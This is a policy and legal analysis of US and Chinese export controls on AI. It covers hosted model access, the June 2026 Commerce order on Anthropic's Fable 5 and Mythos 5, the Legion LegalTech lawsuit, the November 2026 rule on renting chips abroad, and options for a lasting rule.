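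If a model's answer is an export, the exporter under the EAR is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. Just Security concludes that for a closed model this is the developer, which decides who gets an account and what the model refuses to do. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the developer could be liable even if the user got the answer through a jailbreak.

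That last point is in some tension with the 2016 rule, which makes the hacker, not the victim, responsible for technology taken from a database. A developer could argue that a jailbreaker is a kind of hacker, but the developer's own system writes and sends the answer, while a database's owner does nothing when a thief copies a file. Just Security's argument is probably stronger, though BIS has not issued guidance on the question.

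The exception for published information does not cover everything a hosted model writes. Models learn largely from public text, and much of what they write about weapons or sensors repeats it. But a model can also assemble scattered facts into instructions that nobody has written down, and sending those instructions privately to one customer does not publish them.

The outputs theory is the most persuasive of the government's arguments, but it would justify a different order from the one Lutnick signed. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter imposed a requirement on two named models without mentioning particular answers or identifying any controlled items that the answers would help someone build. Users also have, at most, potential access to answers that nobody has requested yet. Mayer Brown allows that BIS may have been concerned only with the models' offensive abilities, rather than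 claiming authority over AI models in general. Even on that reading, an answer containing working attack code might need a licence, but a poem would not.

To justify banning all foreign access because some of the model's answers are dangerous, Commerce would have to argue that it could not stop those answers any other way. Rozenshtein thinks this depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. Requiring a licence for every foreign user might be a defensible precaution if the filters often let controlled information through, but if they almost never do, the requirement prevents a great deal of harmless use for little benefit. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak.

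The theory would also be very hard to apply consistently. An expert may need hours to decide whether one technical document is controlled, and the result depends on who receives it. Just Security gives the example of information that a Canadian in Canada might receive without a licence, a South African in the United States might need a licence to receive, and a Russian in Russia might be forbidden to have at all. A model cannot reliably determine a user's nationality or location. Since all four developers' models produced apparently controlled information in the tests, a strict reading would probably make every major American AI company an unlicensed exporter already.

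### Emerging technology and military intelligence

The two provisions that Lutnick cited do not establish that access to a hosted model is an export. ECRA's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies lets officials act before they finish writing a permanent rule. It may also support the claim that a frontier model is something Commerce can control. But an interim export control still requires an export, and Harvard Law Review finds nothing in either the statute or the regulations to establish that access is one.

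Even if BIS put models on the control list, subscribing to a hosted model would still not be an export. Mayer Brown suggests listing models in the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary entries for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently. Every developer could then see which technical features worry the government.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, applies to items that might reach military intelligence in a short list of countries, even if the exporter first sends them elsewhere. The government could therefore argue that requiring a licence for Britain or Canada is consistent with the text, because someone there might pass the item on to China.

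That argument can be sound for a particular buyer. If BIS had evidence that a trading company in Dubai was supplying the Chinese military, it could require a licence for sales to that company. But Lutnick applied the provision to every foreign person in the world. To defend this, the government would have to argue that the risk of diversion was unacceptable for a Canadian software developer, a London bank and Anthropic's own French engineer, without having examined any of them. It would also have to explain why their nationality mattered, since an American with a subscription could pass on answers just as easily. Lutnick's letter contains little that would support either argument.

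One possible defence of the order's breadth is that Anthropic could not tell who its users were. A control limited to listed countries will miss a Chinese officer who signs up with a false name and a British address. This is a reasonable practical concern, but it would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service. The list of countries in section 744.22 would then have little effect.

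### Sanctions as an alternative

American sanctions law covers services more easily than export controls do. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat can restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners, including transactions in property in which they have an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most such sanctions. Its measures against Russia cover some cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review. OFAC would only have to show that Anthropic had provided a prohibited service to a customer in Moscow, not that the customer had received the model's weights.

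But IEEPA has a limit that the EAR do not have in the same form. Its Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to regulate the export of "information or informational materials", a phrase quoted in a federal court opinion on FindLaw. A chatbot's answers are information in any ordinary sense. However, OFAC has generally applied the exemption to materials that already exist, and it might treat an answer composed on request as a service. A user could reply that the amendment was meant to protect the exchange of ideas, so it should not matter whether a person wrote the text last year or a machine wrote it a second ago.

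The existing emergency orders are not an obvious basis for the June restrictions either. Harvard Law Review considers Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. Its drafters aimed it at imports, and it requires officials to determine which countries or persons are adversaries, a step that a ban on all foreigners would have skipped. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

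Commerce might still cite OFAC's treatment of cloud services as a model for its own. But OFAC acts under a statute that gives the president power over "transactions," while Commerce's statute gives it power over exports, so a broad reading of "transactions" does not automatically apply to "exports."

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

On 23 June 2026, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, asked a court to settle the matter. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that its developers include Canadian citizens who work from Canada. An American company had therefore lost access to the model partly because of the location and citizenship of some of its staff.

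Legion sued the United States in the federal district court in Washington. Anthropic is not a party. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement during the case. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", since a start-up that loses access to the best model for a few weeks may never catch up with its competitors.

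According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA. Legion also argues in its complaint that the model and its answers are informational materials. That argument may matter little, because Lutnick's letter cited ECRA, not IEEPA. The claim that access is not an export under ECRA or the EAR is more relevant, and it looks strong based on their text. A developer in Canada who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives neither weights nor source code, and most of the answers he gets would not be controlled technology.

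The court may never rule on that claim. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, which was a week after Legion sued. Legion had asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it, and courts normally dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left for them to put right. They make an exception when a defendant has voluntarily stopped doing something but could easily start again. Legion could argue that this exception applies because Commerce expressly kept the right to reimpose the requirement. The government could respond that it would do so only in new circumstances, which would call for a new lawsuit. No ruling or dismissal had been reported by early December 2026.

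## Controls on renting AI chips from abroad

BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud computing also protected companies that rented out AI chips. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often use them over the internet in someone else's data centre. On 19 November 2026, BIS introduced a rule to restrict this without declaring that a rental is an export.

### Buying and renting in a third country

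Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself is somewhere else, so a Chinese company cannot lawfully avoid the controls just by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* dates this requirement to November 2023. In a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS began to consider case by case whether chips such as Nvidia's H200 could go to China itself, but it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

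Renting chips abroad let Chinese companies use them without importing them. If a Malaysian firm bought a thousand chips and installed them near Johor, engineers in Hangzhou could train a model on them remotely. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that before November, American export controls did not bar data centres from offering such access.

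The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys from Nvidia. US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned four days before BIS released the rule, and Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) links his departure to scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) identifies her as Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, and reports that he had acknowledged an affair with her. The Information, which published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, also ran a headline saying those ties had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China.

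These are suspicions and press reports, not findings by a court. A figure for sales "to China" doesn't show what happened to the chips. If a Singapore company sent them on to China without a licence, that was diversion, which was illegal long before November. If it kept them in its own data centres and rented them to Chinese customers, the advisory opinions probably allowed that.

### What the November rule requires

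The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the new control in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that directly or indirectly gives certain customers "a significant volume of computing power". Those customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS decides each application case by case, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of renting chips in Malaysia than of buying them there.

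Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre itself can be in any foreign country. A summary of Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations".

"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, launched in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or fewer of a newer chip. According to Morrison Foerster, operators must count data centres together if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole.

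That is far less computing power than a leading developer uses in 2026, but it is still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A customer just under the threshold could do that much computing in about five months. TPP measures the speed of the chips, not how long somebody rents them, so a customer can do more computing without reaching the limit by renting for longer.

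The ownership test applies to companies rather than people. A company in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen counts as Chinese even if all its staff are Singaporean, but a Malaysian bank does not become a restricted customer because it employs a Chinese engineer. Under the June order, by contrast, Anthropic needed a licence to let even one foreign employee use Fable 5.

BIS also expects data centres, foreign chip foundries and exporters to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This check is wider than the headquarters test. A Chinese investor with a 20% stake would not normally make a Singapore company's ultimate parent Chinese, but the seller should find out about the stake and ask who really runs the company. A seller cannot protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware of a high probability that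 something is true.

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or posts for a social media user, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. That may be true of the systems, but the same chips can also train a language model. An operator that relies on the exception will need some way of knowing what its customers run, and cloud customers do not usually want their provider to monitor what they do.

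The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, although press accounts give different dates. Inquisitr, for example, says that it "takes effect in 90 days". The 90 days are for data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to the restricted companies before 19 November. They have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day allowance, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

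### Five more countries

BIS also began to require a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. It cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for all five. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

The list does not follow alliances. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, which has also designated both Thailand and Brazil as major non-NATO allies. BIS is judging whether chips are likely to stay where the exporter sends them. A friendly government may have companies on its territory that resell chips, and it may lack the staff or legal powers to stop them.

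Exporters are exempt from this requirement if the chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. A data centre that Microsoft owns in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while exports to a Malaysian, Japanese or French company there need one. The exemption makes sense if BIS can supervise and punish American owners more easily, but it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets. BIS could have offered the same terms to well-supervised companies from allied countries.

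The exemption covers only the requirement for the five countries. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia that supplies a large Chinese customer is still subject to the end-use control.

BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for the country in the export control system, and it may put the companies involved on the Entity List. It also tightened its checks on foundries that make advanced chips for designers in countries that face a licence requirement, because a company that could not get Nvidia's chips might otherwise design its own and have them made abroad.

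### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese-owned tenant

If a Malaysian company wants to buy 2,000 H100s for a new data centre in Johor, its supplier needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five countries. The supplier would need one even if all the data centre's customers were Malaysian hospitals.

The company's first large tenant wants 1,000 of the chips to train a language model. The tenant is registered in Singapore and pays from a Singapore bank, but its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. A thousand H100s total about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, so the end-use control also applies. The supplier has to tell BIS about the tenant if it knows, or has good reason to suspect, who will be using the chips.

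If the tenant rents only 500 chips, it gets about 7.9 million TPP, and the end-use control does not apply. If it rents another 500 in a second data centre that the operator has linked to the first, the total is again 15.8 million. It is less clear whether the control applies when two unrelated Chinese-owned tenants rent 500 each, because BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. A careful operator would add the two tenants' totals or ask BIS.

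If the Chinese-owned tenant arrives a year after the chips, the supplier did nothing wrong when it shipped them, but the operator needs a licence before it provides the service. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. The same problem could arise without a new contract if a Chinese company bought an independent Singapore start-up that was already renting 1,000 chips from the data centre.

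If the tenant wanted to buy its own chips and only rent space for them in Johor, the older rule on Chinese-owned buyers would apply. That rule has no 12-million threshold, and the supplier would face the presumption of denial.

### Objections to the rule

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." It's reasonable to worry about a technical rule that other departments drafted, because BIS's staff handle the licences and know where companies look for gaps. The outside authorship does not make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it under its own powers.

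Morrison Foerster says that in the rule BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators can point to the advisory opinions if BIS pursues them only for renting out chips. They would have a weaker defence if they had bought the chips for a Chinese company that really controlled them.

Only months earlier, in its guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) had told "bona fide operators" of data centres that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using advanced chips. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined the phrase "bona fide operators". Some of those operators now have 90 days to obtain a licence, so whether they meet the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS processes applications. Those that miss it and carry on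 "face future export restrictions".

Supporters reply that operators had years of warning. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had been using such loopholes "for years". He is right that it made little sense to stop a company from buying chips while letting it rent them in large numbers. But the rule may not close the gap. A Chinese company could spread its work across several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each one, although training a single large model that way is slower and harder. It could also hide its ownership behind a local firm, and BIS would then depend on sellers and operators to notice.

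China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia could lose out either way, since many depend on American chips and some on Chinese customers.

### Why the same method would not work for most model access

BIS could restrict rentals without overturning its advisory opinions by regulating the shipment of the chips. When a supplier ships a server to Johor, the EAR apply to that shipment on any reading, and BIS can make its permission depend on what the buyer will do with the server. BIS does not have to treat a customer in Hangzhou renting it as having received an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it.

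BIS had already introduced a milder control in January 2026. The rule, published in the Federal Register, required companies that wanted to ship certain chips to China to show that the recipient would screen out unauthorised remote users. They also had to list remote users who were located in, or had an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

Chips already in a foreign data centre are harder to control because nobody is shipping them. BIS can use its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. When the Johor operator takes on a large Chinese tenant, it changes the end use of its chips, which counts as a "transfer" even though the chips don't move. If the tenant was there before the rule, there is no new change in end use for the rule to cover. This may be why BIS threatens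 operators with such tenants with restrictions on future exports.

None of this helps with a model that runs in the United States. When an Anthropic model on a server in Virginia answers a question from Toronto, neither the chip nor the weights leave the country, so BIS has no shipment to put a condition on. Chip rental has the same gap. BIS wrote the November rule for computing power in "foreign data centers", so a Chinese company that rents a thousand chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it.

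The method could work if a developer put its model on servers abroad. If Anthropic copied Fable 5's weights to a data centre in Frankfurt, in a form that the operator could decrypt and run, it would be exporting the weights. BIS could then use an end-use control to require a licence whenever Anthropic knew that the Frankfurt servers would be used to serve customers with Chinese parent companies. But Anthropic could avoid the requirement by serving those customers from Virginia, which would make replies slightly slower.

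BIS could also license the chips in Frankfurt on condition that nobody uses them to run American models for restricted customers. The November rule may already restrict such use in extreme cases, since it covers indirect access and BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. A Chinese company whose API calls kept more than 760 H100s busy in Frankfurt might be getting "indirect access" to significant computing power, though an ordinary subscriber would use far less.

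Even where the law allowed such controls, checking the users of an AI model would be harder than checking the tenants of a data centre. A data centre may have a few dozen tenants large enough to matter, and its staff can read their contracts and company records. A popular model has millions of users, most of whom have no ultimate parent company to look up.

### Controlling remote access directly

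ECRA gives Commerce power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access, which broadly means a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. Commerce could then require a licence for the rental itself, even if the chip is in Virginia, without needing a shipment or having to trace the chip back to an exporter. The bill went to the Senate after the House vote in January. BIS did not need it for the November rule, which relies on ECRA's existing powers.

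The bill would settle only part of the dispute over hosted models. The fact that the weights stay on Anthropic's servers would no longer matter, but Commerce would still have to identify a controlled item that the customer is using remotely, and it took model weights off the control list in November.

An earlier BIS proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS based the proposal on emergency powers under IEEPA rather than export law, so it did not have to argue that renting a computer was an export.

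The Biden administration left office without making the proposal final, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind the part on AI training. The proposal would have required cloud companies to collect and check a lot of personal information, and a determined customer might still have used a front company. But officials would have learned who was renting chips in Virginia, which they do not learn under the November rule. They would have learned much less about Johor, because American providers and their resellers would have had to check their customers, but an independent Malaysian company would not.

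## How a lasting rule on model access could be written

Even if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, Commerce would still have to decide which models need a licence and what foreign customers may not do with them. Lutnick's letter settled this for two models from one company, but a lasting rule would also have to work for future models.

### What should bring a model under control

Lutnick used the simplest trigger, the model's name. Such an order makes clear which model it covers, but it doesn't cover a competitor's equally capable model or the developer's next version, which will have a new name within months.

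Officials could instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An essay by Matthew Eitel for the think tank CEPA describes a BIS proposal of September 2024 that would have made developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS used the same figure in its January 2025 control on weights. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, so it knows early whether the rule will apply. But compute is a poor measure of danger. Training methods improve, so a later model can reach the same ability with fewer operations. A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which improves the answers without adding training compute.

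A third trigger is size, the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. China chose this trigger in October 2026, in draft rules that restrict the export of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Anyone who has the model file can count its parameters. But a developer can stay under the limit by building a slightly smaller model or by distilling a large one into a small one.

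Limits on size and limits on compute also cover different models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations. It would be over the Chinese size limit but at less than a tenth of the American compute limit. The American limit would instead cover a model that has 400 billion parameters, uses all of them, and trains on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That model is only a fifth of the size set by the Chinese limit.

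The most direct trigger is a measured dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks. Trump took this approach in his order of 2 June, which directed the NSA to use classified tests to identify covered models. But developers cannot predict the result of a test they have not seen, and testers can miss abilities that users find later. Officials must also decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Without safeguards, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same score, because they are the same underlying model.

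Combining two of these would probably work best. Officials would use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which to control. A small distilled model could still escape testing, so officials would also need the power to require a test when they had specific evidence about a model.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China has produced the most detailed recent example of a written rule. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict the other 26, which companies could still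 export with permission. The prohibited technologies include core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data.

The new catalogue entries were a draft, open for comment until 15 November, but a temporary registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there, and before a foreign party takes over the technology's owner or controller. The company must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by notice, a power similar to BIS's is-informed letter.

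The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a state media-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The article calls this an approval, but the announcement requires only registration.

The main text of the announcement does not mention APIs. One of its registration cases is domestic technology that a company licenses for use abroad, and a broad reading of that might include a foreign subscription. The ministry's spokesperson ruled this out the same day. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, give the ministry's test as whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. Remote use does not meet that test. The ministry's answers, together with the announcement, produce this scheme for restricted models once the catalogue is in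 force:

| How the model reaches a foreign user | Treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or hosted software | Not an export of the model |
| Light version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Installation on servers abroad | Export, needs a licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, can get an automatic licence |
| New public release of the weights | Export, can get an automatic licence |
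| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

China's position is therefore about the same as the one BIS took in its old advisory opinions on cloud software. If Fable 5 were a restricted Chinese model, its developer would not need a licence to let it answer a question from Toronto. But the spokesperson mentioned only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a company could offer a prohibited technology through an API.

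Under the scheme, a Chinese developer needs an ordinary licence to install a very large model in a Jakarta bank's data centre, but it can get an automatic licence to publish the weights, which the bank can then download like anyone else. The ministry says it treats publication leniently to support open-source AI. Because publication still requires a licence, officials also get advance notice of each major release and could use the licensing step to intervene if they changed their minds.

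There is also a loosely worded exemption for partners. The spokesperson promised easier treatment for technology exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need to build their AI capacity and share technology.

### Controlling particular functions

Some of China's entries describe what an AI system does. According to Xinhua, the draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, but only restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Treating them differently makes sense because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, which is why Anthropic set up Project Glasswing. Defenders have much less use for malware that keeps changing to avoid detection.

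This kind of control suits a specialised hacking tool better than a general-purpose model. Any strong coding model can find some software flaws, so the drafters must either cover all such models or define how good a model must be at finding flaws before the control applies.

A provider can, however, switch off one function of a hosted model and leave the rest running. American officials could let foreign customers use Fable 5 for contracts and poems, and require a licence only for advanced hacking work. Foreign customers would lose far less than they did in June. The rule would depend on classifiers, though, and the one that Anthropic trained in June also blocked harmless coding requests. The provider would also need a way to check who may use the restricted functions, but this would involve far fewer people than verifying every user.

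A rule on individual answers would be narrower still, but providers would have to judge millions of them a day. Weights are much easier to control because a developer sends them to few recipients, each transfer is a distinct event, and existing export law already fits such transfers.

### Letter, temporary listing, rule or statute

A letter takes effect within hours, but it binds only one company. Mayer Brown suggested controlling AI models through the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary control-list entries that BIS created in 2012. This route is slower and more public. The Y stands for a letter that depends on the type of item, such as D for software (0D521) and E for technology (0E521). To add an entry, Commerce needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments, and must find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy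 reasons justify the control. An entry lasts a year unless BIS extends it.

BIS used the series for a kind of AI in January 2020, when it listed software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. The entry described the software by its features and named no company, so any developer could check whether its own product was covered. An entry for AI models could describe their hacking ability in the same way. It would still apply only to exports, so it would cover model weights more easily than subscriptions.

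A permanent rule normally takes months of drafting and public comment, but BIS can shorten this. Its November rule on chips took effect on publication, with comments to follow. One part of China's approach is worth copying. Its officials began collecting information at once, while companies could still object to the permanent restrictions.

The United States has not adopted a general rule on foreign access to models since the summer. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, so it cannot impose a licence requirement. The November rule restricts chips, not models.

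Rasser wants Congress to pass a statute that creates a body able to test models credibly and authorises the government to act on the results. Officials who had test results but no legal powers would still resort to tools like the June letter, and if they had the powers but no evaluator, they could act on unverified claims. He also points to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. Legion LegalTech relies on the doctrine in its lawsuit, and it was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. A statute would take longer than any of the alternatives, but it is the only option that could settle whether Commerce may license access at all.

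### Free speech and licensing

Even a statute would have to comply with the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are laws that make people get permission before they speak. In the 1990s, the government required export licences for publishing encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

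Weights are a harder case, because people do not read them to exchange ideas. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because if Congress leaves the protections out and a court later decides that weights are speech, it could strike down the whole system.

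The Supreme Court described the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To forbid a film, the censor must go to court and prove the case, and the court must rule promptly. In later cases the Supreme Court also required clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission merely because they dislike the applicant.

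Export law currently offers few of the safeguards set out in *Freedman*. BIS's rules allow 90 days for a licence application and let the bureau pause that period in several situations. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. A system modelled on *Freedman* might give BIS two weeks to object to the publication of a model's weights, after which the developer could publish unless the government had gone to court.

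A user in Toronto who was denied hosted access would have a weak First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. Foreigners living in the United States generally do have those rights, and so do the American companies that serve them, so the June order would have been most vulnerable where it applied to people like Anthropic's French engineer in California. The government could answer that it was restricting a hacking tool, and courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech.

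Courts usually examine a rule much more strictly if it requires officials to judge content. A rule triggered by a model's answers requires this, while a compute threshold applies regardless of what the model writes.

### Remedies short of a shutdown

The range of responses that Rasser proposes has four levels:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer repairs the flaw and monitors use.
- If a model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer may have to narrow access, meet conditions and keep fuller logs.
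- If a model has a high-risk ability and users can get past its safeguards, the government can temporarily restrict it until the developer fixes the problem.
- An acute threat to national security leads to an emergency order and a classified review.

None of these levels depends on the user's nationality, but officials could still restrict foreign access at the third or fourth level if they had evidence of a foreign threat.

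Rasser would have the agency spend 30 days reviewing each frontier model before release, mostly while the developer does its own testing. If someone later reported an acute danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check that claim against its earlier results. It could then issue a temporary order, and would have to give a written decision within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and developers could challenge it in court.

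This is much fairer than the 90 minutes that Anthropic got, but it would not necessarily be quicker overall, because a temporary order could last longer than the 18 days of the June controls. The order could be narrower, though, and somebody independent would have checked the facts. A dangerous model would apparently stay on sale for up to three days while the agency checked the claim, and an attacker could do a lot in that time. Congress could let officials suspend a single function during the review, which would disrupt most customers little if the claim turned out to be false.

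The agency would also need more staff and money. Rasser suggests building it around CAISI, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped centre. Without that money, the agency would probably rush decisions to meet the deadlines or let orders lapse.

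### Models that anyone can download

An access rule can only withhold abilities that people cannot get elsewhere. In January 2025, a senior American official put US models 6 to 18 months ahead of China's, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). Rasser wrote in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed enough that Chinese companies might soon match Mythos 5. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 had already found the same flaws as Fable 5.

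Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, then published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3, on 27 July, less than four weeks after Commerce lifted the June controls. People's Daily's *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world by number of parameters. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态！累计下载量突破100亿次* (Xie Yuxin, 2026) reports that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads by November. Nobody can recall those copies, though the number of users is far below 10 billion because download counts normally include repeat and automated downloads.

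Chip controls do little to stop a serious user from running such a model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 25 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Adding five more for working space brings the total to 30 H100s, which have a total processing performance of about 474,000, or 4% of the threshold in the November rule. An intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group can afford that many chips, though a hobbyist can't easily do so.

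The encryption controls of the 1990s failed partly for this reason. Eitel cites the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, which says the Clinton administration loosened the controls in 1996 after they had weakened American companies with "little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals."

Access rules can still be useful despite this comparison. A model can be close to the frontier on average but well behind at finding unknown flaws, and even a few months' lead gives defenders time to repair their software. Mythos 5 is a stronger candidate for such a rule than Fable 5. It has fewer safeguards, and if Anthropic's tests are right, foreign users of Fable 5 could have found the same flaws with Kimi K2.7.

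Any restriction will therefore go out of date, probably within about a year. China's commerce ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from its export control list, according to CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). American officials could go further and let a licence requirement expire unless they show every six months that the controlled model is still clearly better at the dangerous task than any model people can download.

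## Ways to exempt allies, and how earlier exemptions fared

Lutnick made no exception for allies in his June order. An allied exemption would free some partner countries, companies or people from the licence requirement, but the drafters would first have to decide how providers should recognise an ally. The four main tests are where the user is, who owns the user's company, what the user's nationality is, and whether the user's organisation is on an approved list.

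### Four tests for who counts as an ally

Under a country-of-use test, anyone who uses the model from inside an allied country is exempt. This is the easiest test to run, because a user's country can usually be inferred from their network address. But users can disguise that address by routing their traffic through another country with a virtual private network. The test can also produce odd results when users are honest, such as exempting a Russian tourist in Paris but not a French diplomat in Nairobi.

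Under a headquarters test, a company is exempt if it and its ultimate parent are headquartered in allied countries. BIS already uses headquarters to decide who may buy advanced chips. Ownership is harder to fake than a network address, though an owner can hide behind a local partner. The test suits companies better than individuals. A self-employed translator, for example, has no parent company, so the drafters would need another rule for individuals.

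A nationality test is closest to the deemed-export rule. The provider has to check a passport or residence permit for each user, which Anthropic had no way of doing in June. The drafters must also decide how to treat dual nationals.

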